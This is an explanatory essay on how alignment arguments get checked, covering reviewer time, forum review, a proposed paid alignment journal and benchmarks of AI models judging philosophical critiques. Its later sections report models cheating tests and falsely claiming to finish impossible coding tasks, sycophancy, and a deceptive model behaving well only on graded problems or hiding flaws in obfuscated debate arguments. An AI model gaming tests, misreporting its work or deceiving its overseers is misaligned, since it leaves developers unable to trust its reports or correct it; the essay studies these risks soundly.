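Cooper and colleagues, who built the dataset of rated critiques, report that rating a short critique of a short text took 5 to 15 minutes on average. At that rate, their 1,458 ratings would have taken 122 to 365 hours, and longer texts would have added to the total. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the ratings (65%), so even a project devoted to judging arguments relied mainly on one reader.

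A book-length report takes much longer to check than a short critique. Suppose the report has 150 pages with one important step on each, and readers leave 300 comments. If each step or comment takes as long to judge as one short critique, checking them all takes as long as judging 450 short critiques.

| Task | One reader | Three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 150 steps | 12.5–37.5 hours | 37.5–112.5 hours |
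| Judge 300 comments | 25–75 hours | 75–225 hours |
| Both | 37.5–112.5 hours | 112.5–337.5 hours |

One reader would need between one and three working weeks. This estimate is probably too low, because the rate of 5 to 15 minutes is for judging a fault that someone else has already pointed out, and finding one can take much longer. Thornley had to look up the theorems that people cited before he could say that none of them supported the claim. A reader who changes their mind about step 10 of a long argument may also have to reconsider the later steps that depend on it. But many comments repeat earlier ones, and a reader can dismiss some of them in seconds.

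Still, the field has enough time to do this for a few important arguments. If the 12 theorists in the headcount each spent a quarter of a 40-hour week on checking, they would have 120 hours a week in total. They could complete three readings of the report and all its comments in one to three weeks.

The group could not check everything this way, so somebody has to choose which work to check closely. Arb Research's review contains about 800 links. Even if three readers spent an hour each on every linked item, the total would be 2,400 hours, or 20 weeks of the group's checking time.

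### One comment and a changed vote

Every year since late 2019, starting with posts from 2018, LessWrong members have nominated older posts, written reviews of them and voted on which have lasting value. The delay lets reviewers take later objections into account. The site has also given prizes for good reviews, as *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* records. But the vote only ranks posts, and authors don't have to answer the reviews or correct anything.

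Belrose and Pope's essay for AI Optimists came up for review more than eighteen months after it appeared. One reviewer gave it "a very grudging +9", the highest possible vote. He disliked much of the essay, including its attempt to do without goals. But he thought its central point was important and underappreciated: the reasoning used to predict bad goals also seems to imply that neural networks can't generalize.

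Hubinger and Wentworth had already defended a corrected counting argument in the comments. The reviewer had read their replies but could not follow their reasoning. He said the problem might be his own and asked someone to explain what a correct counting argument would look like.

Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, and the reviewer lowered his vote to +1. The reviewer explained that he had assumed, without saying so, that training favors programs that run quickly. Byrnes had pointed out that this is different from favoring programs that take few bits to write down.

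The reviewer said what he didn't understand, changed his vote in public and named the comment that had changed it. His case shows that a rebuttal can be available for a long time without helping a careful reader, until somebody explains it in a way that reader can follow. Here the explanation depended on Byrnes, whom the headcount lists as a one-person organization, and the +9 vote might have stood if he had been busy.

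The smaller vote doesn't measure how much of the essay survived. Nobody in the exchange had new evidence about what training favors. The reviewer kept criticizing counting arguments in the same discussion.

One reader's change of mind moves an essay's total by a smaller percentage when more people vote. Suppose nine people give an essay an average of +2. If a tenth reader lowers their vote from +9 to +1, the total falls from 27 to 19, or by 30%. With 99 other voters at the same average, it falls from 207 to 199, or by 4%. But a larger vote is no more accurate if most of the voters have missed the same reply to the essay.

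### Peer review on a forum

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried something closer to academic peer review. In 2021 they wrote in-depth reviews of posts on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, to get a better idea of what peer review in this field would look like. One of the posts asked what people could do with a trillion times more computing power. In LessWrong's annual review, another reviewer called that post's concrete examples "too fun for their own good" and asked how the extra computation would produce new abilities, which is the kind of missing step a reviewer of a conceptual argument needs to look for.

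In a discussion after the trial, *Review AI alignment posts*, an organizer reported that many people still wanted more of a review process. The organizer named Shah and Buck Shlegeris among those who had raised the idea, but both replied that they were not optimistic about such a process.

Shah often found alignment work conceptually confused, or thought it stated points without arguing for them. He thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he considered unlikely. He also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, when he wanted comments on the details. He was already giving authors private feedback on papers, and guessed that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher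 standard.

Another participant replied that a reviewer only has to make different mistakes from the author, not fewer. Suppose an argument has ten faults and the author catches six. A weaker reviewer who has a 50% chance of catching each fault will find about two of the remaining four, while a stronger reviewer who overlooks exactly what the author overlooked will find none. Shah accepted that he had overstated the requirement, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

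The reply gives a good reason to choose reviewers whose training differs from the author's, but it doesn't show that such reviewers exist or would do the work. Another suggestion was to split each review into two parts, one on whether the research matters and one on whether its details are right. The person who proposed this thought that forum discussions often addressed whether research matters but seldom addressed its details. Shah said that academic reviewers mostly concentrate on the details.

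### Paying reviewers

Farquhar, a Google DeepMind researcher who joined the discussion, listed reasons why alignment researchers avoid existing journals and conferences: a four-month wait counts as fast, few reviewers know the subject, and many reviews show little effort. He had been considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews and return them within about two weeks. He worried that the field would otherwise consist of cliques, each happy with its own work and ignoring the others' concerns, in which people rush and make serious logical mistakes. Someone answered that a few people had suggested journals or conferences before, but "they never happened".

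In December 2023, leaders of the US House Science Committee complained to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential. The disputes about coherence and counting partly fit this description, because many of the arguments, objections and replies appeared on LessWrong. But the people involved often disagreed sharply, and some of the critics were academic philosophers.

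Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel are building an alignment journal as its managing editors. In *An alignment journal* (2026), they announced that it would begin with conceptual and theoretical research, which they say conferences serve poorly. It would accept submissions no earlier than April 2026, and they hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

A follow-up post with the same main title, *An alignment journal*, proposes paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn

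$100 + 20 × $20 + $100 = $600.

At the same rates and without bonuses, three standard reviews of a 150-page report would cost 3 × ($100 + 150 × $20) = $9,300. That is about three times the $3,000 per paper the organizers consider reasonable on average, but much less than the $50,000 to $200,000 they say a typical American research paper costs to produce.

The organizers had already tested the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, or about $750 per paper for an average of 2.5 reviews. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to the authors. Slow replies are a particular problem for conceptual work, because an objection may depend on what the author meant. When the organizers described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, so their description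 gives little evidence about whether money improves reviews.

They also paid one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The new journal plans to print one beside the author's abstract, so readers would see criticism they could miss if it appeared only on a forum. For example, a reader of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization would not come across Mikulik's concession, which is in a comment under somebody else's post. But an author who can't agree with the reviewers on the wording may withdraw the paper, and then readers see neither the argument nor the criticism. The abstract would also omit objections raised after publication.

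Some government researchers, including most of those at the UK AI Security Institute, may not accept payment, so the journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity. The organizers also see a risk that outsiders will view the payments as a way for researchers to pocket donations.

### Philosophers as reviewers

Philosophers have the training that many of these disputes require. Thornley and Gustafsson argued about which choices are rational for an agent with incomplete preferences, and Thorstad questioned what it means to say that "most" agents seek power. But some claims, such as Thorstad's optimism about machines learning morality, need evidence that philosophy alone can't supply.

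It is unclear whether the new journal will publish philosophy. When a commenter asked whether it would accept very abstract and speculative work, one of the organizers answered that a journal can review work on a subject well only if it has a good editor for that subject. The organizer also feared that even a slight impression of "softness" could hurt a new technical journal. But the organizer added that there was no point in starting one "if we exclude the sort of work that actually matters", and asked for a list of papers that would make the case for including philosophy. The first four members of the advisory board are computer scientists or AI researchers.

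LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) introduces a philosophy journal that is free to publish in and read. It covers decision theory, the philosophy of AI and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence). Reviewers with that background could judge an argument about completeness or the principle of indifference, but an argument about gradient descent would probably also need a machine learning researcher.

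*Against EA community received wisdom*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, whose movement has funded much AI safety research, makes a general case for institutions like peer review. It argues that many communities have wanted the best way to find the truth together, and that almost every academic discipline has adopted peer review. According to the essay, the people who chose peer review were about as good at choosing institutions as the forums' users, and have been doing it for longer.

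The spread of peer review is some evidence that it is useful, but it may also have spread because universities need a way to decide whom to promote. It doesn't catch every error. Peer-reviewed journals published the psychology articles whose findings later failed to replicate. The power-seeking theorems appeared as a conference paper, but it was a forum reader, Ofer, who got Turner to explain a missing condition.

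### Does more checking lead to agreement?

Open discussion can be much faster than a journal that takes four months. A commenter spotted the mistake in Shah's original formula for a utility function that any behavior maximizes, and Shah agreed. Turner published his narrower conclusion about counting arguments a week after Belrose and Pope's essay appeared. Both happened without an editor or payment.

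These arguments already had an audience, however. MacKinlay and Riedel's journal is meant partly for work that gets little attention on forums, where only the most popular posts are likely to receive close expert scrutiny.

More attention also doesn't guarantee agreement. Shah guessed that he had spent about six months debating the basic disagreements in the field. Another participant in the same discussion thought that efforts such as the MIRI dialogues, a series of published conversations between MIRI staff and other researchers, had changed many readers' minds but not those of the people arguing. Changing readers' minds is still useful, since readers include people who will choose what to work on.

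Another participant thought the field had not tried hard enough to resolve its main disagreements, and guessed that many researchers give Yudkowsky, Soares or Wentworth a 5–25% chance of being largely right about them. With so much at stake, the participant argued, it would make sense for a few experts from opposing sides to spend six months working only on these disagreements. A week of conversation between people from very different schools of thought would usually fail, so that failure shows little about what a longer effort could achieve.

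Two alignment researchers can check each other's reasoning, find no mistake and still disagree, because they don't start with the same probabilities. Much of the dispute about scheming, for example, is over how likely it was before any evidence came in. One commenter found the continuing disagreement alarming, taking Aumann's agreement theorem to mean that both sides must eventually agree. The theorem applies only to people who started with the same probabilities and update them correctly on what they learn. Such people can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same claim.

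Shah thought the main obstacle was finding a line of discussion that would make progress, not a shortage of debate.

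## Can AI systems check conceptual arguments?

If too few people have time to check arguments about alignment, AI systems could do some of the checking. They would have to tell a strong objection from one that only sounds strong. Researchers can't test this skill the way they test arithmetic, because nobody has an answer key. Cooper and colleagues built a substitute by having experts rate critiques and then measuring how closely AI models matched the experts. Their paper is dated September 2025 but was posted in July 2026, so its model results were ten months old when it appeared.

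### What the experts rated

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each taking a position on a topic such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics or politics. Of these positions, 168 come from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. To include some that were hard to judge, the team had models write many critiques, asked its best AI judges to rate them, and kept some of those on which the judges disagreed most.

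Six people produced the 1,458 ratings. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on centrality and strength, which together measure the damage to the position, and on five other dimensions:

- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: whether a reader who makes an effort can work out what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it does nothing, such as a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any.
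- Single issue: whether it sticks to one point.
- Overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

The rubric gives appeals to authority no credit for strength. A critique of dualism whose only point is that most philosophers reject it scores zero, even if most philosophers do. The rubric would therefore give no credit for some of the evidence that changed Karnofsky's mind about AI risk, since he gave weight to what experts said and failed to say.

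### How closely the experts agreed

To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated part of the set. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

The team measured the distance between two sets of ratings by averaging the differences in their scores, with more weight on the overall score. Each person's ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the group's final average before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 from it afterwards. The ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model tested, were 0.169 from it. This comparison slightly favors the people, because their own ratings went into the average. But GPT-5 also did worse in a comparison without that advantage.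 On 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.208 from them.

Three large disagreements survived the discussion. One was about a critique of the claim that poverty does not make people less free because only interference by others can. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that the two are equally unable to walk and so equally unfree. The overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing the raters found the comparison. More careful reading wouldn't settle this, since all the raters already understood the comparison.

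Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings in this set, with the best AI judges' verdicts to consult. This reduced her distance from the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Her impression was that looking again helped much more than the AI verdicts did. Although that is only one person's impression, her recheck is the closest thing in the paper to a trial of AI as an expert's assistant.

### A worthless critique that scored 0.9

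One of the worst AI mistakes was in rating a critique of the argument that derives a moral duty from Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. The critique objects that the argument's first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. The three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

The model correctly classified the premise as a description of a belief, but its conclusion was still that the premise "smuggles in normative content". That conclusion is wrong, because someone who thinks morality is nonsense can agree that Aunt Dahlia has moral beliefs.

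Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong answer without much reasoning. They got models to reason more thoroughly by including worked examples in the prompt, which prevented some of these mistakes but not all. This example is worrying for anyone who wants to use AI to check arguments, because the critique makes a familiar kind of objection in confident language, and the model's explanation sounds just as confident.

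### Scores for the models of 2025

The main test measures how well a model ranks two critiques of the same position. If the expert scores one critique 0.8 and the other 0.3, a model that reverses them gets an error of 0.5, the difference between the expert's scores. A tie gets half that error, and the correct order gets zero. Reversing two critiques that the expert scored almost equally therefore adds little error. The team averages the errors over the pairs for each position, then over all positions.

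Measured against Cooper's ratings, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, OpenAI's o3-pro 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 0.090. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, slightly more than twice that of the best model of 2025. The margin of uncertainty on each figure is nearly 0.02, so the order of these three models means little.

Newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. This was not a foregone conclusion, since a company might train its newer models harder to please users, and a model that aims to please may be a poor critic. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference:

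| Model (2025) | Error without extended reasoning | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

The team's best guess was that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

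Smaller models have also struggled with older tests of argument quality, which ask for labels such as "low", "medium" or "high". *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into one benchmark. On its quality tasks, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters scored about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

### Scores for the models of 2026

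By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests. One checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model that gives a 30% chance that some AI is conscious should not give a 40% chance that some AI is both conscious and suffering. The other consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, most of which the best models already answer correctly.

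The rated critiques make up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each. Because experts disagree somewhat, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on the critiques. The highest realistic score on the index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely expected models to start approaching the limit on the critiques in about a year.

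The 2026 critique scores cannot be compared with the ranking errors in the 2025 paper. As Epoch AI explains, the new score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique too high by the same amount does not lower this score. If the experts give three critiques 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, a model that gives them 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 gets a perfect score, although it has rated a nearly worthless critique as mediocre.

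*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the older measure. In a small evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it answered directly, which suggests that reasoning at length had begun to help. The comparison with GPT-5's 0.080 is rough, because the critiques were not all the same, but it suggests substantial progress in less than a year.

The same project tested an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The model rated 29% of the machine-written critiques 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of those written by people. After further training on a few hundred expert ratings, it rated none of them that highly. Part of the original gap may exist because the team deliberately included in the dataset some machine-written critiques that had fooled AI judges.

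Other researchers have started using the dataset to check whether training has damaged a model's reasoning. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to avoid gambling with their own resources and found their conceptual reasoning largely unchanged. Elliott Thornley, who wrote the attack on coherence theorems, is a co-author.

### What agreement with experts leaves open

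These scores measure how closely a model agrees with a few people, mainly Emery Cooper. If the raters share a blind spot, a model scores higher if it has the same one. Suppose a similar team had rated critiques of the coherence argument in 2016 without having thought about incomplete preferences. The team might have dismissed a critique like Thornley's as a technicality and rated it low, and an AI judge that recognized its importance would have lost points.

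A judge could also do well by relying on superficial clues, such as signs of who wrote a critique. Machine-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. The raters did not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell, and a model might too. To test for this, the researchers who trained the Qwen judge had the critiques reworded, and its improvement persisted. This rules out memorization of the wording, though other superficial clues might survive a paraphrase.

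The texts are also short. A model that can judge a one-paragraph critique of a one-paragraph argument might still miss that a 100-page report uses "goal" in one sense on page 10 and another on page 80. And someone has already written each critique, so the test does not measure whether a model can find a fault by itself.

### What a proof checker can and can't settle

Mathematicians have a much better way to check work by AI. The program Lean can verify every step of an AI-written proof, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

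Lean can check the proof of a theorem about AI, but not whether the theorem's assumptions describe real systems. For example, it can verify a proof that four out of six reward assignments favor avoiding shutdown, but it can't compare those assignments with an actual training run. The proofs of the power-seeking theorems are valid, but people made mistakes when applying the theorems.

Formal checking could still have shortened the dispute over coherence, in which Thornley found that Omohundro had overlooked the completeness assumption. Anyone who tried to prove Omohundro's result in Lean would have got stuck until they added this assumption, which would have made it explicit years before Thornley pointed it out. People would still have had to decide whether capable machines have complete preferences. AI systems that translate informal arguments into formal ones could make this kind of check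 easy, as long as somebody confirms that the translation preserves the original meaning.

### How AI could relieve the shortage of checkers

The simplest benefit is filtering. Suppose an AI system writes 100 critiques of an essay and five are good. An expert who spends 5 to 15 minutes reading each would need 8 to 25 hours. If a second AI system picks out all five good critiques but also 29% of the 95 bad ones, as the untrained Qwen model might, the expert has about 33 to read, which takes 3 to 8 hours. Even a system that makes many mistakes would save the expert two thirds of the time if it rarely rejects a good critique.

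Carlsmith argues for a more ambitious plan, in which people first automate the parts of alignment research that they can check by experiment, because they are good at judging such work. They could then use a huge amount of AI labor to study how to make AI trustworthy on the conceptual parts. For example, researchers who can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3 could train a model on level 1 and see whether it also improves on level 2. If it did, that would be some evidence that it could be trusted on level 3.

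He also points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob isn't clever enough to invent such a story. Similarly, a researcher trusts a colleague's argument more if the colleague is clearly trying to get it right. People know much less about what an AI system is trying to do, so tools that reveal this would make its arguments easier to evaluate.

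Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, and agreed with a reader that companies will want AI that thinks well about concepts because ordinary science needs it. But his plan could fail if a model intends to deceive its developers, since it could behave well on the problems they can grade and badly on the rest. The evidence from easier problems therefore counts only if developers have ruled out this kind of deception. They also can't supply the answers themselves, because, as Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

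### How AI could make checking harder

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to mislead them. One reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval. Suppose a model's early work contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 90. Training removes the kinds of error they catch and leaves the other 10. The work is much better, but reviewers miss every remaining error, so a clean review is now only weak evidence that the work is correct.

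Models can also be sycophantic, which Carlsmith defines as producing output that plays to the biases of whoever is evaluating it. The dataset of critiques doesn't test for this directly, because the models rate arguments between other people. A researcher might get a more favorable review when asking a model about their own theory. Models also misreport their own work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

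Using several AI reviewers may help less than it seems. If three people each have a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model share the same training, so when one misses the fault, the others probably will too. If each copy also has a 20% chance of missing it, the chance that all three do could be as high as 20%. Human researchers also share biases, but they differ from one another more than copies of a model do.

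Some researchers hope to solve these problems through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. If one side makes a false argument, the other is supposed to point out the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long that neither side can locate the flaw. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong.

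Suppose an argument has 200 steps, and each looks 99.5% certain. A judge who examines any one step will accept it. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The judge can't reject every long argument, because a sound one would look the same. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and included the clarity rating partly to address it.

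A judge also can't rely on how confident the critic seems. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one AI system argued for a score on a student essay and another criticized its reasoning. The study measured each system's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own words, and used another model to look for serious failures of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, confidence identified these failures at 0.804 for the first system but only 0.634 for the critic. The study was on essay grading, and no human judged the reasoning, but checking an argument is closer to the critic's task than to the first system's.

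Finally, AI adds to the work that needs checking. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, capped the number of papers each person can submit after rapid growth in submissions. That growth covers many sciences and doesn't show how many of the papers are wrong. But if the number of papers doubles while the number of careful readers stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention on average.

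### Has AI found a fault in an alignment argument?

People raised the objections that led Mikulik to give up part of the theory of mesa-optimization and Turner to explain a missing condition in his theorems. There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an AI system finding a new fault in a published alignment argument and the author accepting it. Researchers may well use AI to look for faults without mentioning it, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence about what the systems can do.

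Old disputes are a poor test of whether a model can find flaws in an argument, because the model may only be repeating published criticism. A current model asked to criticize Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on coherence might bring up incomplete preferences, but its training data probably included Thornley's reply or one of the many discussions of it. A fair test needs arguments that nobody has answered in print.

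Cooper and colleagues' method could use such arguments. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model scores it after seeing how experts rated other critiques of the same position. They report that these scores are fairly accurate. So far their index covers only how well models judge critiques, but they hope to add a measure of how well models write them. In the 2025 paper they complained that machine-written critiques sometimes seemed to make a good point by accident, because the rest of the critique showed that the model had not understood it.
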